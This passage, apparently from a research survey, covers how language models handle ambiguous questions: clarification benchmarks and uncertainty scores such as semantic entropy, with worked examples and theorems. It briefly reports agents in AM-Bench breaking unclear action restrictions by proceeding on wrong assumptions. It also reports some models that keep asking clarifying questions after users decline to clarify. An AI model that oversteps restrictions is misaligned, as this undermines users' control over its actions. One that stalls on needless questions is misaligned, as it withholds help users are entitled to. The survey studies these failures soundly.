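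Requests for short answers often remove these cues. Baan and colleagues printed five examples from OLMo2-13B, and in four of them the one-sentence answer dropped wording that had identified the reading. When asked who has the record for the most strikeouts, the model first said that Nolan Ryan holds the baseball record for strikeouts "by a pitcher". The short version left out "by a pitcher", although batters have strikeout records too. In the fifth example, about the first episode of *Dragon Ball*, the short answer mentioned Japan, which the printed part of the long one did not. Five examples from one model cannot establish a rate, but the lost wording matters for sample sets as well as for users.

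### When the prompt offers the choice

The AmbigQA tests did not prompt the model to ask for clarification. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead told ten models to choose between asking and answering at every turn of a conversation. Each reply had to begin with either "The answer is" or "The clarifying question is".

The conversations start from 1,020 ambiguous requests, such as "Help me write a report", with 85 for each of 12 kinds of ambiguity. Language models wrote most of the requests, and two annotators removed the bad ones. Luo and colleagues continued each request with six kinds of simulated user, producing 6,120 conversations of two or three turns. One user gives precise details, and one refuses to clarify ("Just make the plan for me"). The other four give replies that are vague, off-topic, contradictory or factually wrong. In general, the model should answer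 the precise and refusing users and keep questioning the others.

Average scores across the six kinds of user ranged from 57.9% to 77.1%. Luo and colleagues mainly found that models answer too early as a conversation goes on. Qwen2.5-7B made the right choice 87.4% of the time on the first turn but only 20.9% on the third, and GPT-4.1 fell from 77.7% to 55.9%. Gemini 2.5 Flash held up best, at 79.7% on the third turn. Third turns occur only with the four unhelpful kinds of user, so most third-turn errors are probably premature answers.

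How often models answered prematurely on the first turn depended heavily on the kind of ambiguity. Nine of the ten models asked for clarification on more than 90% of requests with an unclear goal, such as the one about the report. When only the scope was unclear, as in "Tell me about quantum computing", DeepSeek-V3 asked 16.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 27.1%. The benchmark counts the remaining replies as mistakes, although a short overview seems a sensible reply to that request.

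The models also asked for clarification when they shouldn't have. Gemini 2.5 Flash made the right choice 97.4% of the time with contradictory users but only 14.5% of the time with users who refused to clarify, because it kept asking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 36.8% with precise users, who had already supplied the missing details. Reluctance to ask depends heavily on the prompt. GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 77.7% of the opening requests in ClarifyMT-Bench but only 0.3% of the ambiguous questions in Su and Cardie's test. The ClarifyMT-Bench requests are more obviously incomplete, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

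### Models from 2026

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 tended to answer ambiguous questions on the first turn, even though newer models know more facts, which should make it easier to notice a second reading. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested both models on 1,142 ambiguous AmbigQA questions without mentioning ambiguity. A simulated user had one reading in mind and corrected the model whenever it assumed another. GPT-5.4 made 0.81 wrong assumptions per conversation, and Claude Opus 4.6 made 0.88.

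Dutta and colleagues ran one conversation for each of the 3,649 readings of their 1,142 questions. Only 31.8% of GPT-5.4's conversations and 30.5% of Claude's were free of wrong assumptions and repeated or irrelevant questions. A system that always assumed a single reading per question would do about as well, scoring 31.3% (1,142 / 3,649). The test probably exaggerates the harm to real users, though, because it weights rare and common readings equally.

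Telling GPT-5.4 to ask whenever it detected ambiguity reduced wrong assumptions from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation, but repeated questions rose from 0.12 to 1.83 and the average conversation grew from 1.9 turns to 4.2. The share of clean conversations dropped to 24.6%. GPT-3 had mostly failed to follow a similar instruction in 2022, whereas GPT-5.4 asked too often. A more detailed prompt, which Dutta and colleagues revised after reviewing examples of both kinds of mistake, raised the share of clean conversations to 39.5%.

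For models released in the second half of 2026, the evidence comes mostly from agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) removed or blurred information in 48 computer tasks and ran them 20,160 times with five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3. It tested each model in four harnesses, the programs that supply a model with context and run its tools. How often an agent asked for clarification varied more between harnesses than between models, so a rate measured in one product may not apply to the same model in another.

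When the goal was unclear, the agents' task completion rate was 57.2 percentage points lower than on the fully specified version, partly because some stopped to ask. When a restriction on their actions was unclear, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but compliance with the restriction fell by 73.0 points. Agents seem to ask when they cannot continue, and much less often when they can continue on a wrong assumption. The second case resembles a factual question where the model readily settles on one reading. In half of the restriction tests, though, the instructions omitted the restriction, so the agents had little reason to ask.

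*NFTBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, on tasks involving digital ownership tokens. The models could finish a task, declare it impossible or ask the user, which is similar to answering, abstaining or asking for clarification. Some instructions left open a decision that only the user could make, such as whether to transfer a token or rent it out. Ten of the 15 models succeeded on at most 30% of the synthetic tasks of this kind. This is weak evidence about ordinary questions because the set is small and the subject is specialised, but it gives no reason to think that the problem has disappeared.

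Asking more often also helps little if the questions are poor. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) reports that when programming requirements were ambiguous, advanced models often failed to ask about the missing information. Extra reasoning before the reply could improve the code but did not reliably improve the questions.

### Whether users want to be asked

None of these tests shows that users would have wanted a clarifying question. The decision rule depends on what share of people mean each reading, but AmbigQA records only which readings annotators found. For example, its annotated answers to "How long do contestants get to answer on Jeopardy?" are 5 seconds for a regular question, 30 for the final round and 15 for the online test that prospective contestants take. Few people who ask this are likely to mean the online test, and answering both main readings in one sentence could be faster than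 asking which one the user meant.

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 real users everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or an apartment. Half received a recommendation straight away, and the other half first answered two questions about their preferences. Those who answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood.

After answering the assistant's questions, people also checked its recommendations less carefully. Average reading time fell from 81 seconds to 55, and the share of recommendations accepted unchanged rose from 46% to 60%. Two of the three recommendations each person saw broke a stated requirement of the task. People accepted 52% of these faulty recommendations after answering questions, compared with 39% when the assistant had asked nothing. They were more likely to accept an error in a part of the decision that a question had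 covered (60%) than an error elsewhere (43%).

This suggests that a clarifying question can make people trust an answer more than it deserves, which matters when a model asks which meaning the user intended and then guesses the answer. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of being asked. People who answered questions also received recommendations that matched their stated preferences, while the others received a random match, so a better fit may explain part of their satisfaction and readiness to accept the recommendations.

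## Does agreement among samples predict correctness when questions are ambiguous?

Because models rarely ask for clarification on their own, a system needs another way to detect that an answer may be wrong. Agreement among sampled answers predicts correctness fairly well on clear questions. On ambiguous questions, results range from nearly as good to no better than chance. Much of this variation comes from differences in what researchers count as a correct answer.

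### Counting repeated answers

Cole and colleagues tested ambiguous questions directly in 2023, using Google's PaLM model and two scores simpler than semantic entropy. The original experiments on semantic entropy, by Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar in 2023, did not examine ambiguous questions. Farquhar and colleagues later reported an average across many datasets, which does not show how semantic entropy performs on ambiguous questions alone.

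Repetition is the share of ten samples that match the greedy answer. Diversity is 1 minus the ratio of different answers to samples, so despite its name, a high value means there are few different answers. If the greedy answer to the Gimme Shelter question is "Clayton" and the samples split 6/4 between Clayton and Fischer, repetition is 0.6 and diversity is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. A 9/1 split raises repetition to 0.9 but leaves diversity at 0.8.

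The table compares both scores with likelihood, the probability the model assigns to its own output. The coverage figures are for a minimum accuracy of 80%. The AmbigQA columns cover ambiguous and clear questions together.

| Score | AUROC, clear questions | Coverage, clear questions | AUROC, AmbigQA | Coverage, AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.843 | 44.2% | 0.731 | 17.4% |
| Diversity | 0.814 | 44.8% | 0.767 | 16.1% |
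| Repetition | 0.830 | 45.4% | 0.821 | 26.2% |

On clear questions, agreement among ten samples predicted correctness only slightly better than the likelihood of a single answer. On AmbigQA, likelihood became much less reliable, while the reliability of agreement hardly changed. The prompt format may explain part of this gap. The prompt examples showed PaLM how to write an interpretation of an ambiguous question before answering it, and the likelihood includes the probability of that extra text. If the interpretation can be phrased in many ways, the likelihood can be low even when PaLM consistently gives the same answer. Agreement depends only on the final answers.

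The scoring was also generous, because it counted an answer as correct if it was right for any of the annotated readings. Under a stricter rule, the answer had to be right for the annotated reading closest to the interpretation PaLM had written. The AUROC of repetition then fell only to 0.812, and coverage fell to 20.6%. Neither rule tests whether the answer fits what a particular user meant. PaLM could get full marks for consistently naming Merry Clayton, even though that answer would not help a user who was asking about the tour.

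It is a little surprising that repetition predicted correctness so well, because a model that alternates between two right answers gets a low score. This is probably because PaLM did not alternate this way very often. It answered only 44.8% of the questions correctly even under the generous rule, so most of the variation in its answers probably came from missing facts. Variation should be a worse guide for a model that knows more of the valid answers, and later experiments support this.

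A system can also have a good AUROC but answer too few questions to be useful. With two smaller versions of PaLM, repetition had AUROCs of 0.805 and 0.814 on AmbigQA, almost the same as with the largest. But coverage fell from 26.2% with the largest to 3.4% and 0.4%, respectively, because the smaller models gave too few correct answers to reach 80% accuracy on more than a few questions. With Flan-PaLM, a version of the largest model further trained to follow instructions, coverage was 52.9% using repetition and 27.3% using likelihood. For the original PaLM, five samples gave most of the benefit of ten (an AUROC of 0.801 against 0.821).

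Cole and colleagues also tried to predict whether a question was ambiguous. They used the number of different answers, the share that disagreed with the greedy answer, whether PaLM wrote an interpretation of the question, and a direct request to label the question. The best method was right 58% of the time on a set in which 53% of the questions were ambiguous. Repetition among the samples could therefore help a system decide whether to answer, but the samples were almost no help in deciding whether to ask for clarification or abstain.

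### Three versions of the same question

The ambiguous and clear questions in AmbigQA are about different things, so a score could do worse on the ambiguous ones simply because they are harder. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by preparing three versions of each of 539 questions. They started from questions that Yang, Yoo and Lee (2024) had rewritten for *MAQA* to have several correct answers.

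The clear version has one correct answer. An example is the question of which football club was the first to win the European Cup, the Cup Winners' Cup and the UEFA Cup (Juventus). The unclear version leaves out essential information, in this case by replacing the tournament names with "all three of those tournaments". The third version is clear but accepts any of several valid answers, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War."

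GPT-5 drafted the questions, and graduate students checked them. The unclear ones were the hardest to write. Of 592 drafts, the students edited 218 and rejected 26, partly because they wanted every reading to be equally likely.

Goloburda and colleagues tested 16 uncertainty scores on five models. A reply to an unclear question counted as correct only if the model asked for clarification or declined to commit to an answer. Three models never did either, and none did so more than 3.5% of the time. The prompt told the models to give only a short answer, which discourages clarifying questions, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. The prompt is still useful for testing the scores, because it makes nearly every reply to an unclear question an error that a good score should flag.

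#### The prediction rejection ratio

The main measure is the prediction rejection ratio (PRR). Software discards answers one by one, starting with the most uncertain, and tracks the accuracy of those that remain. The PRR compares the average accuracy along the way with the averages for random and perfect discarding:

PRR = (score − random) / (perfect − random)

Suppose a model answers four questions and gets two wrong, and software discards its answers one at a time. Discarding both wrong answers first is perfect, and takes accuracy from 50% to 66.7%, 100% and 100%, an average of 79.2%. Discarding at random leaves accuracy at 50% on average. If the software follows a score and discards a wrong answer, then a right one, then the other wrong one, accuracy goes from 50% to 66.7%, 50% and 100%, an average of 66.7%. The PRR is then (66.7 − 50) / (79.2 − 50) = 0.57. A PRR of 1 is perfect, 0 is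 no better than chance, and a negative value is worse. Goloburda and colleagues stop after discarding 75% of the answers, since a system that declines nearly everything has no practical use.

#### What unclear questions do to the scores

The table gives the PRR of five of the scores, averaged over the five models. Sample disagreement is the average difference between an answer and the other samples. Semantic density measures how much of the sampled probability belongs to answers close in meaning to the greedy answer. For stated confidence, the model reads its own answer and gives the probability that the answer is correct.

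| Score | Clear, one answer | Several valid answers | Clear and unclear together | All three versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Answer likelihood | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Sample disagreement | 0.511 | 0.386 | 0.358 | 0.320 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

All 16 scores did worse on average when some of the questions were unclear or lacked a single answer. Semantic density was the best score on clear questions, but not when the test also included the other versions.

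When a question is unclear, the model tends to settle on one reading and give consistent answers, so semantic entropy is lower than it is for wrong answers to clear questions. Goloburda and colleagues say that unclear questions "deflate" uncertainty, but their detailed results suggest that disagreement among the samples is still a useful warning sign. The average AUROC of semantic entropy fell only from 0.79 to 0.74 when they added the unclear questions.

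Their figures also let us calculate how well semantic entropy separates unclear questions from right answers for the three models that never asked for clarification. GPT-4.1 gave 511 right and 28 wrong answers to the clear questions, and semantic entropy separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.731. Adding 539 unclear questions, all counted as errors, lowered the AUROC to 0.715. The AUROC for separating the unclear questions from the right answers is therefore (567 × 0.715 − 28 × 0.731) / 539 = 0.714. The same calculation gives 0.71 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.73 for Llama 3.3 70B.

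Samples often vary more when a question lacks a necessary detail. These results are considerably better than those from the attempts to detect ambiguity with PaLM, but the ambiguous questions were also easier to detect. Unlike most AmbigQA questions, they contain phrases such as "those tournaments" that clearly refer to something missing, and the annotators removed questions with one dominant reading.

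#### What several valid answers do to the scores

Samples can disagree even when all of them are correct, because a question may have several valid answers. If a model gives each of N valid answers a probability of 1/N, its uncertainty, measured as entropy, is ln N, or 1.61 nats for five answers, although it never gives a wrong one. Grouping answers by meaning does not help, because the valid answers have different meanings.

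Answers at different levels of detail, like the BSkyB launch dates, add to the problem. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) gives the example of "in the 1920s" and "in the early 20th century", which semantic entropy treats as competing answers.

The effect of having several valid answers varied widely by model. Between clear questions and questions with several valid answers, the PRR of semantic entropy fell from 0.743 to 0.237 for Llama 3.3 70B and from 0.454 to 0.252 for GPT-4.1. For the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, it rose slightly, from 0.611 to 0.640. Goloburda and colleagues suggest that smaller models may have learned only one valid answer and keep repeating it, while larger models have learned several and vary their answers. If so, agreement will become a worse guide to correctness on such questions as models learn more. The GPT-4.1 figures are rough because the model made so few mistakes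 on the clear questions.

Stated confidence was even less stable. For GPT-4.1, its PRR was 0.855 on clear questions, by far the best result for that model, but fell to 0.305 when the unclear ones were included. The stated confidence was a good indicator of whether the model had the facts, but a poor one of whether the question could have a definite answer.

#### Reasoning models

Goloburda and colleagues ran a smaller test with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, which reason before they answer. Token probabilities are not available for these models, so the test covered stated confidence and four scores that need only the text of the samples. The table includes two of the four: counting meanings, which is the number of different meanings among the samples, and the similarity score, which summarises how similar all the samples are to one another.

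| Model and score | Clear, one answer | Several valid answers | Clear and unclear together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, counting meanings | 0.441 | 0.182 | 0.355 |
| GPT-5.4, similarity | 0.729 | 0.405 | 0.445 |
| GPT-5.4, stated confidence | 0.625 | 0.475 | 0.577 |
| GPT-5.6, counting meanings | 0.340 | −0.029 | 0.265 |
| GPT-5.6, similarity | 0.506 | 0.314 | 0.304 |
| GPT-5.6, stated confidence | 0.478 | 0.209 | 0.387 |

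The similarity score beat stated confidence on clear questions with both models, but stated confidence was better once the unclear questions were included. This is the reverse of what happened with GPT-4.1. Using newer models did not in itself make sampling more reliable. Newer models may be better at recognising a missing detail when they look back at their answers, although two models are too few to establish a trend.

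### When agreement must track correctness

In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026) explain these failures with two theorems. Semantic entropy must be related to a model's errors when every question has exactly one correct answer, but this relationship is not guaranteed otherwise.

They compare the model's distribution over meanings, p, with the true distribution of answers, here called t. The total uncertainty is the cross-entropy of the two, which splits into two terms:

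total uncertainty = H(t) + KL(t ∥ p)

H(t), the entropy of the true distribution of answers, is zero when only one answer is correct. KL(t ∥ p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one and is zero when they match. Tomov and colleagues define uncertainty about the facts as this divergence. When only one answer is correct, it equals −ln of the probability that the model gives to that answer.

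#### High entropy

Suppose only one answer is correct and the model's entropy is at least some threshold δ. The probabilities are then so spread out that no answer, including the correct one, can have a probability above some limit α. The divergence is therefore at least −ln α.

For example, if there are two possible answers and the entropy is at least 0.673 nats, neither answer can have a probability above 0.6. The divergence is therefore at least −ln 0.6 = 0.51, regardless of how good the model is.

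#### Low entropy

When entropy is low, one answer has most of the probability, but it could be the wrong one. The second theorem therefore also assumes that the model's average loss is small. The loss on a question is −ln of the probability the model gives to the correct answer, so a confident mistake produces a large loss, and a model with a small average loss can't make many of them.

Let L be the average loss and P the share of questions with an entropy of at most δ. Let γ be the lowest probability that the top answer can have at that level of entropy. Among the low-entropy questions, the share for which the top answer is correct is at least

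1 − L / (−ln(1 − γ) × P)

For a threshold of 0.325 nats, γ is 0.9. If 80% of questions fall below the threshold and the average loss is 0.2, the top answer is correct on at least 1 − 0.2 / (2.303 × 0.8) = 89% of those questions. If the average loss is 1, the lower bound drops to 46%.

The theorem supports trusting agreement only when the model is already accurate on the kind of question being asked, and its guarantee applies to a set of questions as a whole, not to any particular question. It is therefore consistent with the many unanimous wrong answers that Ma and colleagues found.

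#### Several correct answers

Suppose ten samples split 5/5 between two names. The divergence is 0 if both names are equally correct, but −ln 0.5 = 0.693 if only one is.

Tomov and colleagues prove that this can happen with any distribution over K answers. The true distribution could be identical to the model's, with a divergence of 0, or the only correct answer could be the one to which the model assigns the lowest probability, with a divergence of at least ln K. No formula that uses only the model's answer distribution can distinguish these cases, so neither better grouping nor more samples would solve the problem.

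Disagreement among several models is also an unreliable sign of error when a question is ambiguous. Suppose three models each put all their probability on a different answer. They disagree as much as possible, but if all three answers are equally correct, the average of their distributions is exactly right.

This result shows what is possible in principle. Among the questions people actually ask, high entropy might still usually coincide with missing knowledge, and only an experiment can show whether it does.

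#### Tests with known answer distributions

Such an experiment needs an estimate of the true distribution of answers to each question. Tomov and colleagues took questions from MAQA and AmbigQA, reworded them to request a single answer, and counted the English Wikipedia passages supporting each possible answer. For "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?", they found 188 passages for Elsa and 91 for Anna, which gives estimated probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. The final datasets have 468 questions from MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA. For comparison, they used TriviaQA, whose questions they treat as having one correct answer each.

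They then took pairs of questions and measured how often the one with the larger divergence also had the higher semantic entropy. Chance would give a value of 0.5. The table shows the results for four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, with 30 samples per question.

| Gemma 3 model | TriviaQA | MAQA questions | AmbigQA questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 4B | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| 12B | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
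| 27B | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.65 |

As model size increased, semantic entropy predicted correctness better on TriviaQA but worse on the MAQA questions. This fits the pattern Goloburda and colleagues found. A small model's answers vary mostly because it has not learned the right answer, whereas a large model's answers may vary because it has learned several good ones.

Tomov and colleagues describe performance under ambiguity as close to random, which is fair for the MAQA questions, where semantic entropy scored between 0.52 and 0.59 across six main models. The description is too strong for the AmbigQA questions, where the scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.67. AmbigQA's true answers are less evenly spread, with an average entropy of 0.64 nats compared with 1.11 for MAQA. On the questions with the most evenly spread answers, many scores fell below chance, so higher entropy tended to mean that the model's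 distribution was closer to the true one.

Using the models' internal states did not help much. Tomov and colleagues trained small neural networks on them, which scored 0.69 to 0.80 on TriviaQA but only 0.56 to 0.64 on the MAQA questions. Post-training added another difficulty because the assistant models' semantic entropy fell to zero for most questions, even when several answers were correct.

These experiments measure how closely a model's answers match the proportions in Wikipedia, which is not quite the same as correctness. A model that answers "Elsa" every time is always right, but its distribution does not match the proportions of 0.67 for Elsa and 0.33 for Anna. If "Anna" gets a probability of 0.01, the floor that Tomov and colleagues use for answers missing from the samples, the divergence is about 0.9 nats. A model that guesses between the two names in the Wikipedia proportions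 has a divergence of 0, but its answers are no more correct, and few users would care about the difference.

The researchers also studied ambiguity that a clarifying question cannot resolve. For example, someone who asks for the name of one princess doesn't need to be asked which princess they mean. The proof also applies to questions with two readings, because it uses only the answer distribution, but the measured scores are weaker evidence about such questions.

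### Why MAQA gave the opposite result

Yang and colleagues had reached a much more favourable conclusion with the original MAQA questions. Their dataset has 2,042 questions: 642 on general knowledge, 400 on mathematics and 1,000 on common sense. Each has several correct answers, and the model has to list them all. One asks for the judges in the 2007 season of *Britain's Got Talent*, who were Simon Cowell, Piers Morgan and Amanda Holden.

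Yang and colleagues sampled five responses per question from each of five models and measured how closely the responses matched. They scored each response by precision, the share of its listed answers that are correct. The table shows the average AUROC for predicting whether a response was correct, alongside results for comparable single-answer questions.

| Task | Agreement: one answer | Agreement: several answers | Stated confidence: one answer | Stated confidence: several answers |
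|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.652 | 0.619 |
| Mathematics | 0.927 | 0.913 | 0.638 | 0.636 |
| Common sense | 0.645 | 0.658 | 0.583 | 0.528 |

Agreement among responses predicted correctness nearly as well when questions had several correct answers as when they had one. The score for entropy fell more, from 0.749 to 0.682 on general knowledge, but was still better than chance. It was based on the entropy of the first token of each listed answer, not semantic entropy, so it can't be compared directly with the figures from Goloburda and colleagues or Tomov and colleagues.

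The results differ mainly because the model was given different tasks. Suppose a model can correctly name all three judges. When asked to list them, it gives the same three names every time, so the samples agree and are correct. When asked to name just one, ten samples may split 4/3/3 among the judges. Semantic entropy is then 1.09 nats, close to the maximum for three answers, although every sample is correct. The model has the same knowledge in both cases, but only the second request has several correct answers.

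Whether agreement predicts correctness also depends on how correctness is defined. If the model always replies "Simon Cowell", the samples agree and Goloburda and colleagues would count each answer as correct. Tomov and colleagues would count this as a failure unless Wikipedia mentioned hardly anyone else. Yang and colleagues would give the reply a perfect precision score, because precision does not penalise it for leaving out the other two judges.

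MAQA therefore shows that agreement still predicts correctness when a question has several answers but only one complete list of them. This doesn't contradict the other experiments, and it gives little reason to trust agreement when the model has to pick one of several valid answers. Even in MAQA, agreement was less predictive when Yang and colleagues combined single-answer and multi-answer general-knowledge questions. For GPT-4, its AUROC was 0.789 and 0.774 on the separate sets but 0.713 on the combined set. The typical level of agreement probably differs between the two kinds of question, so no single threshold suits both, and a real system would receive a mixture.

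Yang and colleagues also tested one model, Llama 3 8B, on AmbigQA. Agreement predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.823 on questions with one annotated answer and 0.825 on those with several. They explain that AmbigQA questions are worded as requests for a single answer, so the model picks one reading and responds to that. This is reassuring if an answer to any reading is good enough. It is still a problem for a system that should sometimes ask the user, because the samples can agree on one reading when the user meant another.

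### Adding an estimate of ambiguity

If the meaning of a high score depends on whether the question is ambiguous, a system might do better with an estimate of ambiguity alongside the score. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) built such a system in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*. They drew ten samples per question at a temperature of 1 and computed six uncertainty scores, including semantic entropy. They then trained a small neural network to predict from one or more of these scores whether the model's answer was wrong.

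To add the estimate of ambiguity, they trained a separate classifier to give the probability that a question is ambiguous. In their "gated" design, two networks predict errors, one for ambiguous questions and one for clear ones. The system averages the two predictions, weighted by the estimated probability of ambiguity a:

prediction = (1 − a) × prediction for clear questions + a × prediction for ambiguous questions

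If a is 0.5, both networks have equal influence. In an alternative design, one network predicts errors, and the system adjusts its tendency to reject an answer in proportion to a. The researchers also ran versions that used the datasets' own ambiguity labels instead of the estimate. The table gives the PRR of the gated design for Qwen3-14B. "Prompted change" is a score based on how much the model's answers change when the prompt already contains an earlier answer.

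| Dataset and score | No ambiguity information | Estimated ambiguity | Dataset labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.513 | 0.471 |
| AmbigQA, all six scores | 0.555 | 0.571 | 0.575 |
| TriviaQA, semantic entropy | 0.641 | 0.759 | 0.673 |
| TriviaQA, prompted change | 0.204 | 0.568 | 0.196 |
| TriviaQA, all six scores | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.788 |

The estimate helped a lot when the system had only one score and much less when it had all six. With all six scores on AmbigQA, the gated design improved the PRR by 0.037 for A²Search, a model trained to handle ambiguity, by 0.016 for Qwen3-14B, and by at most 0.001 for the other three models.

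Oddly, the estimates often worked better than the labels they were trained to reproduce. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a probability contains more information than a yes-or-no label. That may be part of the explanation, but it doesn't easily explain the results with prompted change on TriviaQA, where the dataset labels made the score slightly worse and the estimates nearly tripled its PRR. The classifier had probably learned to detect something other than ambiguity that predicts the model's errors, such as the difficulty of the question. The TriviaQA labels are also less reliable, because a language model assigned them.

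The effect of the scoring rule is even clearer in a third dataset, which contains yes-or-no questions about disputed claims, such as whether the Middle Ages were the Dark Ages. When the evidence conflicts, both "yes" and "no" count as correct, so a model can hardly give a wrong answer. Using the true labels raised the PRR for Qwen3-14B from 0.499 to 0.967, mostly because the labels identify which answers cannot be wrong. The dataset also has only 234 training questions and 100 test questions.

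Ambiguity remained difficult to estimate. On AmbigQA, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.73, depending on the model. Semantic entropy alone reached only 0.54 with Llama 3.1 8B, consistent with the weak results Cole and colleagues got from PaLM's samples. Using the model's internal states gave 0.71 to 0.73. These states therefore seem to contain some information about ambiguity that does not appear as variation in the model's answers, and a system with access only to sampled text cannot use it.

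The researchers also acknowledge that the classifier needs training questions with ambiguity labels, which aren't available for many subjects. They acknowledge too that they chose their settings on the same questions they used to report the AmbigQA and TriviaQA results, so those figures are probably somewhat better than they would be on new questions.

In one of their examples, better error prediction can work against asking for clarification. The question "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" has two accepted answers, 256 levels in total or 21 before the difficulty stops increasing. A system that used only semantic entropy predicted a 73.8% chance of error. Adding an estimate of the question's ambiguity lowered the prediction to 0.0%, which is right if either answer counts as correct. But "256" would still mislead a player who wanted to know when the game stops getting harder. The ambiguity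 estimate is the useful output for that player, and it was only 0.53, compared with 0.44 for a clear question about the number of lines in a sonnet.

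## Methods that try to tell ambiguity from missing knowledge

Sampled answers to the original question can differ because the question is ambiguous or because the model lacks the knowledge to answer it. To separate these causes, several research groups have asked the model clarified versions of the question, simulated the user's reply, shown the model one of its own answers before asking again, or given all the answers to a second model. Some of these methods detect ambiguity better than counting distinct answers does, but usually by a modest margin, and they can mistake guessing for ambiguity.

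### Comparing answers across clarified questions

The entropy identity requires answers under each reading of the question. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, had a language model write the readings. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model writes several clarified versions of the question.
2. The model under test answers each version ten times.
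3. A language model groups the answers that have the same meaning.
4. Software computes the entropy of all the answers pooled together, and the average entropy within each version.

The average within versions is the estimate of missing knowledge. The pooled entropy minus that average is the estimate of ambiguity. Here are some invented counts for a model that knows who sang on the recording of "Gimme Shelter" but is less sure about the tour:

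| Version of the question | Clayton | Fischer | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the 1969 recording | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| On tour | 2 | 8 | 0.500 |
| Both versions pooled | 12 | 8 | 0.673 |

The average entropy within versions is (0 + 0.500) / 2 = 0.250 nats, so the estimate of ambiguity is 0.673 − 0.250 = 0.423 nats. Most of the uncertainty would disappear if the user specified the intended reading, so there is good reason to ask for clarification.

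Now suppose that a weaker model receives the clear question about the recording in two equivalent wordings. It names Clayton six times out of ten for one wording and five times out of ten for the other, and otherwise names Fischer. The entropy of the pooled answers is 0.688, and the average entropy within each wording is 0.683. Only the difference of 0.005 is attributed to ambiguity, so the system should abstain rather than ask for clarification.

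Clarified versions can also reveal a reading that is missing from ordinary samples. The model in the table might name Clayton in all ten answers to the original question, yet it names Fischer when the question mentions the tour. However, every version usually has the same weight, so a reading that one user in a hundred has in mind counts as much as the most common one.

In 2023, Hou and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on 200 AmbigQA questions, with GPT-4 writing the clarified versions. Their estimate separated ambiguous from clear questions with an AUROC of 0.717, compared with 0.549 for semantic entropy and 0.586 for repetition. Asking GPT-3.5 directly how likely the question was to be ambiguous gave 0.550. They also built AmbigInst, a set of 364 inputs for 25 tasks. Fifteen of the tasks have vague instructions, such as sorting a list of objects "in ascending order" without naming the property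 to sort by. On AmbigInst, their estimate had an AUROC of 0.813, compared with 0.660 for semantic entropy.

When the clarified versions came from the datasets themselves, the results improved greatly, to 0.898 on AmbigQA and 0.967 on AmbigInst, so finding the readings seems to be the hard part. The AmbigQA figure is probably too favourable, because the annotators wrote clarified versions only for questions they considered ambiguous.

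Some generated versions make no sense, so the software drops any version that the model declines to answer every time. If the model declines only some of the time, the software counts this as a sign of missing knowledge.

### Degrees of similarity instead of groups

Clarification ensembling uses the same grouping step as semantic entropy, so it can put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in different groups. Walha and colleagues keep the clarified versions but replace the groups with a similarity score between 0 and 1 for each pair of answers. They call the result spectral uncertainty.

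GPT-4o writes up to ten clarified versions, and the model under test answers each one ten times. The software uses a sentence encoder to calculate the similarity between each pair of answers, puts the results in a matrix with one row and one column per answer, and divides every entry by the number of answers. The eigenvalues of this matrix sum to one and replace the group shares in the entropy formula. The software calculates this entropy for the pooled answers and for each version separately, then subtracts as before.

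Suppose five answers are "1998" and five are "1 October 1998", and the similarity between the two forms is s. The only eigenvalues that can be above zero are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. If s is 0, both are 0.5 and the entropy is 0.693 nats, as for two separate groups. If s is 1, the entropy is 0. If s is 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1 and the entropy is 0.325 nats. A near match therefore gives an intermediate entropy, whereas a method that groups the answers would have to give either 0.693 or 0.

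On AmbigQA, spectral uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.692 with Phi-4, compared with 0.635 for clarification ensembling. With Llama 4 Maverick, the figures were 0.604 and 0.595. The test used 200 questions, and with a roughly even split between ambiguous and clear ones, an AUROC near 0.65 has a standard error of about 0.04. The difference with Llama 4 Maverick is therefore too small to show that either method is better.

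The gains on AmbigInst were much larger (0.864 against 0.717 with Phi-4), but I doubt that graded similarity explains them. Many answers there contain the same words in a different order, such as "Apple, Book, Pen" and "Pen, Book, Apple", and the encoder places them close together. Walha and colleagues therefore raised the setting that controls how fast similarity falls with distance from 1 to 100. This reduces the similarity of two answers at a distance of 0.4 from about 0.85 to practically zero, so most different answers are again almost separate groups.

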